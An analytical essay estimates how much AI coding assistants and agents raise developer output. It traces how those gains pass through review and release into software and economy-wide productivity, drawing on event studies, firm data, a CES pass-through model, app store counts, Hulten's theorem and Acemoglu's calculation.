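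### Do the event study and the trials agree?

Demirer and colleagues say that their autocomplete results are consistent with the company trials, which tested the same product at about the same time. But they compare a 36% rise in commits with a 26% rise in pull requests, and the agreement is much weaker when each outcome is compared separately. Close agreement would be a good reason to trust their method for agents, where there is no comparable set of trials to check it against.

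| Outcome | Event study | Company trials | Same companies, before and after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% (2.9) | 14% (10.0) | 7% (2.3) |
| Pull requests | 11% (2.7) | 26% (10.3) | 6% (1.7) |

Commits rose three times as much as pull requests in the event study, but only half as much in the trials. The event study and the trials differ by 22 points on commits, with a standard error of about 10, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large. They differ by 15 points on pull requests, which could easily be due to chance.

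The last column uses the most similar method, because Cui and colleagues also compared adopters with people who had not adopted, without using the lottery. Here the pull request figures are fairly close (11% and 6%), but the commit figures are very different.

The populations studied may explain some of the difference between the estimates. A person working alone on a public project can commit straight to the main version without opening a pull request, whereas a Microsoft developer usually needs one to merge code. The event study also averages individual percentage changes, while the trials express the gain as a percentage of average output. The two studies support a positive effect of autocomplete, probably between 10% and 40%, but they don't agree closely enough to show that the event study measures agents accurately.

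### Scaling the trial estimate

Suppose a forecaster scales the estimate anyway. In the event study, the combined gain in commits is about five times the gain from autocomplete alone (179/36), so she multiplies 26% by five and gets 130%. If she uses pull requests, which the trials counted, the ratio is 13.5 (148/11) and she gets about 350%. The tools are the same in both calculations, but the second result is so high because she has divided by 11, a small number with a large proportional error.

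Comparing levels of output is more stable. In the event study, developers with all the tools completed 2.48 times their baseline number of pull requests, and those with autocomplete completed 1.11 times theirs. Multiplying the ratio of the two, 2.24, by the trials' 1.26 gives 2.82, a gain of 182%. The same calculation for commits gives a gain of 158%. But nearly all of the result now comes from the event study, and replacing the trials' 26% with 20% lowers the pull request gain only from 182% to 168%. A forecaster who trusts the event study that much might as well use its agent estimates directly.

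Scaling also assumes that each generation's gain adds to the previous one's, but there is evidence against this. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent. Commits rose 36% in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool, and 3% in projects that already used an AI-equipped editor such as Cursor.

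The 3% estimate comes from only 117 projects, and its 95% interval runs from about −14% to 23%. Those projects were also larger and more popular, which may make it harder to merge an agent's work quickly. Some of the editors had built-in agents, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents to autocomplete. Still, the difference between 36% and 3% is a reason not to add up gains measured on different people.

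### Estimates from companies using agents

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limits on use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

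He and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each developer's output before and after she first used one of the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising as she used AI more. Their preferred estimate, which combines both effects, is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

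The initial 12% is better supported than the rest, which comes from an association between output and the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated by the previous month. Some of that association reflects reverse causation, because people who complete more work also accumulate more code. He and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

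Other reasonable methods give smaller estimates. Treating adoption as a single step yields a 22% gain with the same monthly adjustment. Comparing adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted yields 14% or 18%, depending on the technique, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to other changes during that period instead of to AI. That is plausible, but those other changes could also have caused the rise.

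There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests rose 44% in projects created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. He and his colleagues regard the firm as an unusually favourable case and its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

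Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of over $10,000 a year. Forecasters can no longer ignore the cost of the tool when estimating the gains.

Two other results fall in the same range. Demirer and colleagues cite gains of 35% to 40% from earlier research on newer tools, including Suproteem Sarkar's 2026 study of Cursor. The Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues, which He et al. cite, found that engineers completed roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though those may also have been their busiest weeks.

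### Why estimates don't carry over

The disagreements above are due partly to chance and partly to differences in method. A number measured on one generation of tools may also fail to apply to the next for more basic reasons, each of which has signs a forecaster can look for.

**Pull requests differ in size between firms, and agents can change their size within a firm.** Developers at He's firm completed about 21 pull requests a month before the mandate, while those at Microsoft completed fewer than four a month in 2022, but this doesn't mean that developers at He's firm were five times as productive. In the event study, autonomous agents increased developers' pull requests by 72% but their commits by only 34%, so an agent's pull request probably contained about half as many commits as a person's. At He's firm, pull requests got longer instead.

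The sign to look for is a change in the ratio between two measures of the same work, such as commits per pull request or lines per pull request. If the ratio shifts after adoption, at least one of the measures no longer means what it did. (Lines are a poor yardstick on their own, because agents tend to write wordier code. The section on AI companies returns to this.)

**People attempt different tasks.** Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. They also started using 1.2 languages that did not appear in their earlier history. Part of this may be reverse causation, since someone starting a project in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent. Quispe and Xu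 call the result an association. But about two-thirds of the increase remains when they exclude commits that credit Claude.

This makes time savings hard to interpret. Suppose a developer uses an agent to rewrite a program in two hours, and the job would have taken 20 without it. She saved 18 hours only if she would have done the rewrite anyway. If she wouldn't have, the rewrite was worth less than 20 hours of her time, but presumably at least the two she spent, so her net gain is between zero and 18 hours. Counting all the new work at the time it would have taken without the agent will therefore overstate the benefit, possibly by a lot.

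One sign of this problem is that the mix of work shifts towards new languages or new kinds of project just as developers adopt the tools. Another is that people abandon tasks when they can't use AI, as some did in METR's second trial.

A trial needs a comparison group of people who work without the tool, and by 2026 few such people were left. At He's firm, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study. METR couldn't get enough developers to give up AI even for half their tasks.

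Demirer and colleagues solved the shortage by using developers from a year earlier as the comparison group for the agents. Those developers were working in 2024, when Copilot and ChatGPT were already common, so the measured effect is the gain from agents over the tools of 2024, not over working without AI. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

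When a comparison group is failing, participants refuse or drop out, or the results depend heavily on whom adopters are compared with. At He's firm, the one-step estimate is 42% without the monthly adjustment, 22% with it, and 14% when adopters are compared with colleagues who had not yet adopted the tool.

**Early adopters differ from everyone else.** The developers at He's firm who adopted first were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. Comparing each developer with her own past removes that difference in level, but it can't show how much the tool would have helped the people who waited. Claude Code's large effect in the event study may also reflect who uses it. Demirer and colleagues point out that it runs from a command line, and that its users may be more sophisticated programmers who would get more out of any tool.

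To check whether early adopters gain more than later ones, researchers can compare groups that adopted the same product at different dates, measuring each group's gain the same number of weeks after adoption and with the same model. If each later group gains less, an average over early adopters will be too high for the rest. A large difference in gains between products with similar abilities is weaker evidence of the same pattern.

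**Models improve while the study is running.** Demirer and colleagues separately analyzed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits peaked early, then fell and levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest large models behind the tool. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025. Copilot's first users in 2022, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such late rise. The researchers conclude that better models rather than practice caused most of the growth.

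He and colleagues instead emphasize accumulated use, and they could not separate the effect of one model from that of the next. When they added a fake release to their analysis, in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The effects of experience and better models are hard to separate because early adopters gain experience as the models improve.

The timing in the Claude Code data favours better models as the explanation, since practice would not produce a jump at a release date. But those data cover only the first weeks after the release, and some of the jump could come from people trying out the new model. Demirer and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi's finding that Cursor users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the late-2025 releases, mostly for more complex tasks. So the new models may have changed what people attempted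 as well as how fast they worked.

A sign of this failure is a rise among long-standing users that coincides with real model releases but not with made-up release dates. The study's average then covers a mixture of models and is probably too low for the latest one.

### A number for 2026

The table lists the main estimates for agents, converted to output gains where necessary. METR measured time per task, and the other estimates are based on the number of pull requests.

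| Evidence | Output gain | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| METR, returning developers, late 2025 | 22% (−8 to 61) | Probably too low, because developers withheld tasks |
| METR, new developers, late 2025 | 4% (−8 to 18) | The same |
| Sarkar and another study, as Demirer and colleagues cite them | 35–40% | Differences in tools and settings |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | 46% | Other methods give 14% to 22%, and the raw rise is 109% |
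| Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents, 2025 | 66% | 43% after subtracting Docker's effect, and 9% for the busiest tenth |
| Demirer and colleagues, interactive and autonomous agents, 2025 | 137% | Counts pull requests that agents opened themselves |

People's own estimates tend to be higher. In an early 2026 METR survey, technical workers judged that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. These estimates deserve little weight because developers judged their own speed so badly in METR's first trial.

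Several of the better estimates lie around 40% to 45%. The gains were still growing when the studies ended, so a central output gain of about 50% seems a reasonable judgment for the agents of spring 2026, with a range from 10% to 150%. This is equivalent to a time saving of about 33%, with a range from 9% to 60%. Models have improved since then, so a forecaster at the end of 2026 should lean towards the upper half of the range, except for teams that mostly maintain old code.

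The 50% gain is relative to developers most of whom already had autocomplete or a chatbot. To estimate AI's total contribution since 2022, one could combine it with the gain of about 20% from the company trials, which gives 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 times the output without AI. If gains from successive tools overlap, as Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest, the multiple is lower, perhaps not much above 1.5.

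## From code written to software released

The estimated 50% output gain from agents is a gain in pull requests. A change reaches users only after it has passed review, been integrated with other changes and been released, and AI may speed up those steps less than it speeds up writing code. A forecaster therefore needs to know the pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to a later one. If pull requests rise by 50% and releases by 10%, the pass-through is a fifth.

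### How far the gains fall

In their event study of GitHub users, Demirer and colleagues measured output at six stages. The table shows the percentage gains for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. "Projects" is the number of separate code repositories a developer worked on in a week.

| Product adopted | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2 | 50.8 | 35.9 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
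| Interactive agents | 741.3 | 187.0 | 109.1 | 65.5 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Autonomous agents | 658.3 | 52.4 | 33.6 | 71.8 | 13.8 | none |
| Docker (no AI) | 182.6 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |

Adopters of interactive agents changed 741% more lines of code, but their releases rose by only 20%. With autocomplete, a 228% rise in lines came with 10% more releases. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they cannot publish software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

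The right ratio depends on which measure of output the forecaster starts from. The company trials counted pull requests, so the relevant pass-through for interactive agents is the gain in releases divided by the gain in pull requests, 20.3/65.5, or 31%. Dividing by the gain in lines of code would give less than 3%, and applying that to a gain in pull requests would greatly understate AI's effect on releases. For autocomplete, the same ratio is 93%, but both gains are so small and imprecise that they barely constrain its true value.

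Some of the fall between lines and commits probably comes from agents' wordy code, which inflates the line count. Wordy code can't explain the fall between pull requests and releases, and splitting work into smaller pull requests can't explain why projects and releases rose at all.

The Docker row is harder to dismiss because Docker doesn't write code, yet its adopters' gains shrink in much the same way, from 183% more lines to 12% more releases. Lines and files may vary widely with how busy a developer is, while releases follow a steadier schedule. Docker's gain in releases is also slightly larger than autocomplete's. The gain for interactive agents is 8 points larger than Docker's, but that difference has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance.

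### The weak-link argument

Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and its only reviewer can check ten. If a tool lets the team write twenty, it still can't release more than ten a week until somebody reviews more. Economists call this the weak-link argument. If every step is essential, the slowest one limits the whole process. Michael Kremer's 1993 version is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

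Real teams are less rigid, because automated tests can replace some review, and a reviewer can skim. Demirer and colleagues allow for this by treating each stage as a mixture of two inputs, the output of the previous stage (x) and the effort that people or AI put in at this one (e). The stage's own output is

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on the previous stage's output. Now multiply x by a factor A and leave e alone. Dividing the new output by the old gives the factor by which this stage's output grows:

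[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- A is the growth factor at the previous stage, so a 26% gain means A = 1.26.
- θ (theta) is the percentage by which this stage's output rises if it receives 1% more from the previous stage and nothing else changes. It lies between 0 and 1, and it takes the place of α, which drops out of the division.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. At zero, the stage needs them in fixed proportions, as with the single reviewer. Above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for scarce review.
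- ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. At σ = 1 it is zero, and the growth factor becomes A^θ.

Take σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimate, and an illustrative θ of 0.5. Then ρ = −0.75/0.25 = −3. For a 26% gain, 1.26^−3 is almost exactly 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, and 0.75^(−1/3) = 1.10. So a 26% gain shrinks to 10% one stage later. A 180% gain shrinks to 24%. If the previous stage's output grows without limit, A^ρ falls to zero and the factor settles at 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26, so no tool that helps only with earlier stages can raise this stage's output by more than 26%. (That this ceiling equals the trial estimate is a coincidence.)

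| σ | θ | After a 26% gain | After a 180% gain | After an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 17% | 52% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12% | 67% | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 79% | no limit |

For a gain as small as autocomplete's, the result is roughly θ times the gain whatever the elasticity σ, so forecasters could safely ignore σ in 2023. They can't ignore it now, because it greatly affects the result for the larger gains from agents. In distant forecasts, σ determines almost the entire result.

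The same formula works for several stages. If σ and θ are the same at each, two stages in a row act like one stage with θ² in place of θ, and three act like one with θ³. A tool's effect on releases therefore depends on where it enters. With Demirer and colleagues' estimates (σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75), a 26% gain in lines of code passes through five stages and leads to 4% more releases. The same gain in pull requests passes through only two stages and leads to 12% more. Over those two stages θ² is 0.56, so the illustrative value of 0.5 is close to what the estimates imply for all the work between pull request and release.

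### How solid is the estimate of 0.25?

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ and θ from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete directly helps with only one stage, writing lines. They started from the 228% gain in lines and looked for the pair of values that best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. They assumed the same σ and θ at every stage, so they were fitting two unknowns to five data points, and they call the result suggestive.

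One way to test the values is to apply them to Docker, starting from its 183% gain in lines.

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Autocomplete, predicted | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Docker, measured | 68% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |
| Docker, predicted | 52% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The model fits Docker only slightly worse. The more likely explanation is that some of the decline comes from how these six measures respond to a busy period, in which case σ = 0.25 partly describes the measures. The model might instead describe software production in general, whatever the tool, but Docker packages programs that already exist, so it is hard to see why its benefits would start with writing lines of code and fade from there.

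The results for interactive agents are more encouraging. When the model starts from their gain in lines, it predicts gains in files, commits and pull requests that are only a third as large as the measured ones, which makes sense if agents also help with those stages directly. When it starts from their 65.5% gain in pull requests, it predicts 21% more releases, close to the measured 20%. It is less accurate for the number of projects, the stage in between, where it predicts a 34% rise and the measured rise was 25.5%.

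The maximum gain in releases from faster coding remains uncertain. The computer science blog Muratbuffalo, reviewing the work of Demirer and colleagues, estimated it using Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a computer gains when only part of a job runs faster. If a fraction P of the work speeds up by a factor S, output rises by a factor of 1/[(1 − P) + P/S]. From the gains in commits and releases, the blog inferred that P is about 35%, close to the share of the week it thinks developers spend writing code. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 53%.

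Amdahl's law is algebraically the same as the pass-through formula with σ = 0.5. Fitting the autocomplete and interactive results with σ = 0.25 instead puts the maximum possible gain from faster coding at 20% to 24%. Both versions match the gains so far, but their maximums differ by a factor of two or more.

### What a count of releases misses

Releases are a coarse measure of finished software. For each developer and week, Demirer and colleagues counted the projects that published at least one release that week and to which the developer had committed code in that week or the previous eleven. A small bug fix counts the same as a complete redesign, and a project's second release in the same week is not counted. If agents let a team put twice as many features into its usual monthly release, this measure shows no gain.

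Counting the releases of every project a developer contributes to can also show a gain where none exists. A developer who starts contributing to a second project gets credit for its releases, even if colleagues would have published them anyway. Users of interactive agents worked on about 25% more projects and had 20% more releases, so perhaps no individual project shipped any faster.

The release analysis includes only about 12% of the agent adopters in the commit analysis. A percentage gain needs a starting level above zero, so the researchers had to drop everyone whose projects had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excludes people who shipped their first program thanks to an agent, which pulls the estimate down. Those who remain are also probably more active than average, and active developers gained less at every stage. Among the 10% with the most releases before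 adoption, releases did not rise (−0.7%, standard error 2.1). Some of the drop from 109% to 20% may therefore come from comparing different people.

The effect also varied by product. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code but about 1% or less among users of GitHub's interactive agent and of OpenAI's Codex, although the Codex users opened 62% more pull requests. In the pooled data, the effect on releases grew gradually, as expected if code takes months to reach users, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

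All of this evidence concerns public projects on GitHub. A company that runs its software as an online service can put each merged change live within hours and may never publish a numbered release, so its pass-through from merged pull requests to working software could be close to 100%. The evidence also leaves out programs that organizations write for their own staff, which may be where agents add most. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Nobody checked whether the home-made tools worked, and purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment. But a tool that replaces a subscription has economic value that neither GitHub releases nor app stores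 record.

### Moving people and AI to the later stages

The pass-through formula holds effort at later stages fixed. That assumption may be reasonable for the first few months with a new tool, but it is too pessimistic over several years.

Suppose a developer spends half her week coding and half reviewing, and every finished change needs both in fixed proportions (σ = 0). A tool doubles her coding speed. If she still splits her week equally, she finishes no more than before, because review limits her output. If she shifts enough time from coding to reviewing for the two to keep pace, each change takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of its old time, and she finishes 33% more. This is Amdahl's law with P = 0.5 and S = 2. So a firm can get a sizeable gain even when the two kinds of work cannot replace each other at all, provided people can switch between them. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers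 to use smaller teams and shift staff towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

At the firm where pull requests doubled, He and colleagues found that each reviewer came to handle about twice as many. Within months of the chief technology officer's announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than human ones did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The shares of changes that the firm later reversed or had to fix did not rise. By those measures, review did not slow the firm for long. However, AI's share of the code grew fastest in the last few months of the study, which left little time for hidden faults to surface.

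Some people expect human review to disappear. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing, which is everything review is for. It also argues that requiring people to inspect all AI-written code only creates the next bottleneck, and that for routine changes this inspection already takes more effort than it is worth. The argument is strongest for defects and style, where tests can check an agent's judgment. It is weaker for spreading knowledge, since engineers who no longer read the code will probably understand it less well when something breaks.

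The production model allows for this outcome. It assumes that AI output counts only once a person has checked it, and it includes a parameter for how much output a person can check per hour. As that amount grows, the stage needs less human time, and if it needs none, it no longer limits output. The ceilings in the table above apply only while some later stage depends on people. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over later stages.

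Some evidence suggests that AI-written code is fit for lighter review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with those written by people in popular projects. The agents' pull requests contained warning signs of security flaws no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up per line. But people may have given the agents easier, better-defined tasks. Total follow-up would also rise if agents wrote many more lines, and pull requests from Claude Code were about eight times the median size of the others. The study concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck, with each Copilot pull request needing several human reviews.

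The textile industry offers a precedent for clearing one bottleneck after another. The essay *the final bottleneck* describes how faster weaving made yarn scarce, faster spinning then strained the supply of fibre, and people eventually mechanized that too. This took about sixty years, from the flying shuttle of 1733 to the cotton gin of 1793. Software is moving much faster. At one firm, automated review overtook human review in months. Some later stages will change more slowly, such as agreeing on what to build or getting a client's or regulator's permission to switch it on.

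### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four online stores, leaving out the products of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, though a released program can still go unused. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play declined for a long time, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to around 60,000. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

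The researchers then added up the use that each month's new products attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the Google and Chrome stores. Total use was flat on the two phone stores and fell for Chrome extensions, a decline that began before agents arrived.

Estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower show a similar pattern in the App Store. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that new apps rose 84% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to 235,800. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store* (Digital Trends) puts the total for the first half of the year at roughly 560,000, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. That pace is well above the previous peak of 890,000 a year in 2016. Downloads across the whole store grew by just 2% over the same half-year, according to *App Store added nearly as many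 new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

These counts are a poor way to check how much of the code professional developers write becomes released software, because many of the new apps come from people who had never made software before. Digital Trends describes a Chicago engineer whose first app took seven weeks and got 1,300 downloads. His second took about a week and got 20,000.

Flat use might mean that the extra apps are worthless. Demirer and colleagues lean towards that view because a growing share of new apps have hardly any users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. They conclude that the new apps don't even match users' tastes better. But the share alone can't establish this. If the share of apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14% while the number of apps doubles, a third more apps reach ten ratings.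 Users may therefore be better served even if their number hasn't grown.

Forecasts depend on why app use has stayed flat. One possibility is that AI speeds up writing an app but not the testing, polishing and market research that make it worth having. Better agents could remove that limit. The other is that people have no attention to spare. Leisure hours and the top ten places in a search result are fixed, so even excellent new apps would mostly take users from one another, and better agents would not help. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. They also have barely a year of data on agents, and new products take time to gain users.

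Limited attention is mainly a problem for consumer software. A program that saves an accounts department ten hours a week is valuable even if few people use it, and it doesn't compete for people's free time. App store data contains little information about such programs, so flat downloads are weak evidence that AI-assisted coding adds nothing to the economy.

### A pass-through for the forecast

If pull requests rise by 50%, the measured pass-through of 31% implies about 15% more releases, and the formula with σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 implies 18% more after two stages. Both figures use data from people who adopted their tools by the end of 2025, before most teams had reorganized their reviewing. A slightly higher figure of 20%, which is a pass-through of 40%, therefore seems a reasonable central estimate for agents in 2026.

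The range around this estimate has to be wide. Developers who already release often may see no increase in releases, judging by the busiest tenth in the event study. At a company where merged changes go live at once and automated review keeps up, nearly the whole 50% gain could reach users. By the same formula, a 20% gain in pull requests from autocomplete, the tool used in the trials, would lead to about 9% more releases, and the choice of σ makes little difference to that result.

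## From tasks to economy-wide productivity

The effect of a developer's time saving on national output depends on how much of the economy consists of similar work. Economists usually estimate this effect with Hulten's theorem, published in 1978. By this rule, the 21% time saving from the company trials would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by about half a percent if AI helped a broad range of office tasks that much, or about a quarter of a percent if it helped only software developers. Forecasts of ten-year gains that use the same rule range from about 0.5% to about 20%, mainly because the forecasters chose different inputs.

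### Hulten's theorem

To apply the theorem, a forecaster multiplies the percentage cost saving in an activity by that activity's share of GDP. Suppose firms in a $10 trillion economy spend $100 billion a year on bookkeeping, and a new program cuts that cost by 10%. This frees $10 billion worth of labour and equipment, so the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same inputs.

The forecaster doesn't need to know where the freed bookkeepers go. In a competitive economy, firms hire until an extra hour of work is worth just what it costs, so an hour is worth about the same in bookkeeping as in the next best job. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the rule as

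d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP, and d stands for a small change. If a technology makes just one input more productive, the right weight is the producer's spending on that input as a share of GDP. For a coding tool, that means developers' pay.

The rule assumes that markets are efficient. If monopolies or taxes keep some industries too small, an hour of work is worth more there than elsewhere, so it matters where the freed workers go. The rule also assumes that the change is small, which is a more serious problem when applying it to AI.

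### When the saving is large

Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the same very small loss of productivity in either should reduce GDP by about the same amount. The theorem is less accurate for large losses. If Walmart lost half its capacity, shoppers could go to other stores, but if power plants lost half of theirs, much of the economy would stop.

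Baqaee and Farhi use this comparison to show that the theorem is only a first approximation. When electricity becomes scarce, its price soars and its share of spending grows, so each further loss does more harm than the last. When an activity gets cheaper, its share of spending shrinks if it and other inputs are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1), so later savings apply to a smaller base. If σ is above 1, firms buy so much more of the activity that its share grows.

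The table shows how much total output rises when an activity that starts at 2% of all costs gets cheaper. Software development makes up about that share.

| σ | 21% saving | 80% saving | Activity becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.3% | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5% | 8.0% | no limit |

Hulten's theorem works well for a saving of 21%, where σ hardly matters. But when the saving is 80%, the highest result is five times the lowest, and a forecaster can't choose between the results using the theorem alone.

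Most of the evidence that Baqaee and Farhi review puts σ between industries below 1. They calculate that this raised the world output lost to the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61%. A σ below 1 also slows long-run growth, because spending shifts from industries that improve quickly to those that improve slowly. By their estimate, this effect (known as Baumol's cost disease) took 20 percentage points off total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014.

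Competing firms within an industry can easily replace one another, so a single firm's productivity gain has a larger effect than the theorem predicts. A coding tool that all software firms adopt is closer to an industry-wide change. Each further gain from it is therefore more likely to add less than the last, unless cheaper software leads firms to buy much more of it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

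In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years by multiplying four numbers. Most later forecasts adapt this calculation.

1. **Exposed tasks: 20%.** Eloundou and colleagues had rated, with help from GPT-4, how much of each work task AI could do. Acemoglu weighted the ratings by each occupation's share of US wages.
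2. **Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years: 23%.** Svanberg and colleagues had estimated this share for computer vision. For the rest, AI would cost more than it saved. Together the first two inputs imply that AI will affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. **Labour saving on an affected task: 27%.** This is the average result of two experiments with generative AI.
4. **Labour's share of costs: 0.535.** The rest of a task's cost is equipment, buildings and other capital, which AI doesn't reduce in this model. The total cost saving is therefore 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

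The result is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. In an earlier draft, the ten-year figure was 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's blog post about that draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), describes a gain of 0.71 points *a year* as plausible.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% if the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, and up to about 1.56% if firms respond as they did to earlier automation. In his model, the extra investment doesn't make people better off, because they consume less to fund it.

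He considers even 0.66% an upper bound, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. He assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much in harder tasks, such as those where the right decision depends on context. If 73% of exposed tasks are easy, the average saving falls to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 80% of its former value, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative.

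The 27% labour saving is the average of a time saving and an output gain, which are different measures. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, which equals a time saving of 12%. Using 12% instead of 14% lowers the average to 26% and the final result only slightly, from 0.66% to 0.64%.

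The 23% is more doubtful. Small firms often can't justify the cost of automated product inspection, which may require cameras and a specially trained system, but a language model can help with a new task as soon as somebody types a request. If every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 2.9%.

### Why he left out the laboratory trial of Copilot

Acemoglu knew of a much larger result for programming. In a laboratory exercise, Peng and co-authors had asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those using Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a time saving of 55.8%.

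He left this result out of his baseline because he thought such large gains were less likely to apply broadly. Including it would have raised the average saving to 37% and the TFP gain to 0.89%. He gets about the same TFP gain by assuming that AI chips keep getting cheaper.

The company trials support his decision, since they found a time saving of 21%, less than half as large. That is also slightly below the 27% he chose, so leaving out programming altogether would have made little difference to his estimate. Averaging the company result with those of the writing and customer service experiments gives a time saving of 24% and a TFP gain of 0.6%.

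### The company trials in the same formula

A forecaster who relies on the company trials alone can replace the 27% with 21%. This gives 0.046 × 0.21 × 0.535 = 0.52%. The ends of the trials' confidence interval, time savings of 6% and 32%, give 0.15% and 0.79%.

This substitution biases the result downwards, because the saving in Acemoglu's formula applies only to tasks that AI affects, whereas the trials' 21% covers a developer's entire job. With the 41% saving on coding alone from the earlier example, the formula gives 1.0%. Half a percent is therefore a cautious reading of the trials, leaving aside whether other office workers would gain as much as developers.

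### Developers as a single occupation

The narrower calculation applies the trial result only to software developers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), US employers employed 1,687,890 of them in May 2025, at average pay of $148,100. Their combined pay was $250 billion, or 2.3% of the $10.85 trillion that the survey implies for all 155 million employees.

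The 21% saving is the right one here because the weight is now developers' whole pay. The forecaster can also drop the 23% factor for tasks worth automating, since 90% of professional developers in the JetBrains survey already used coding agents at least weekly. The TFP gain is then 0.023 × 0.21 × 0.535 = 0.26%.

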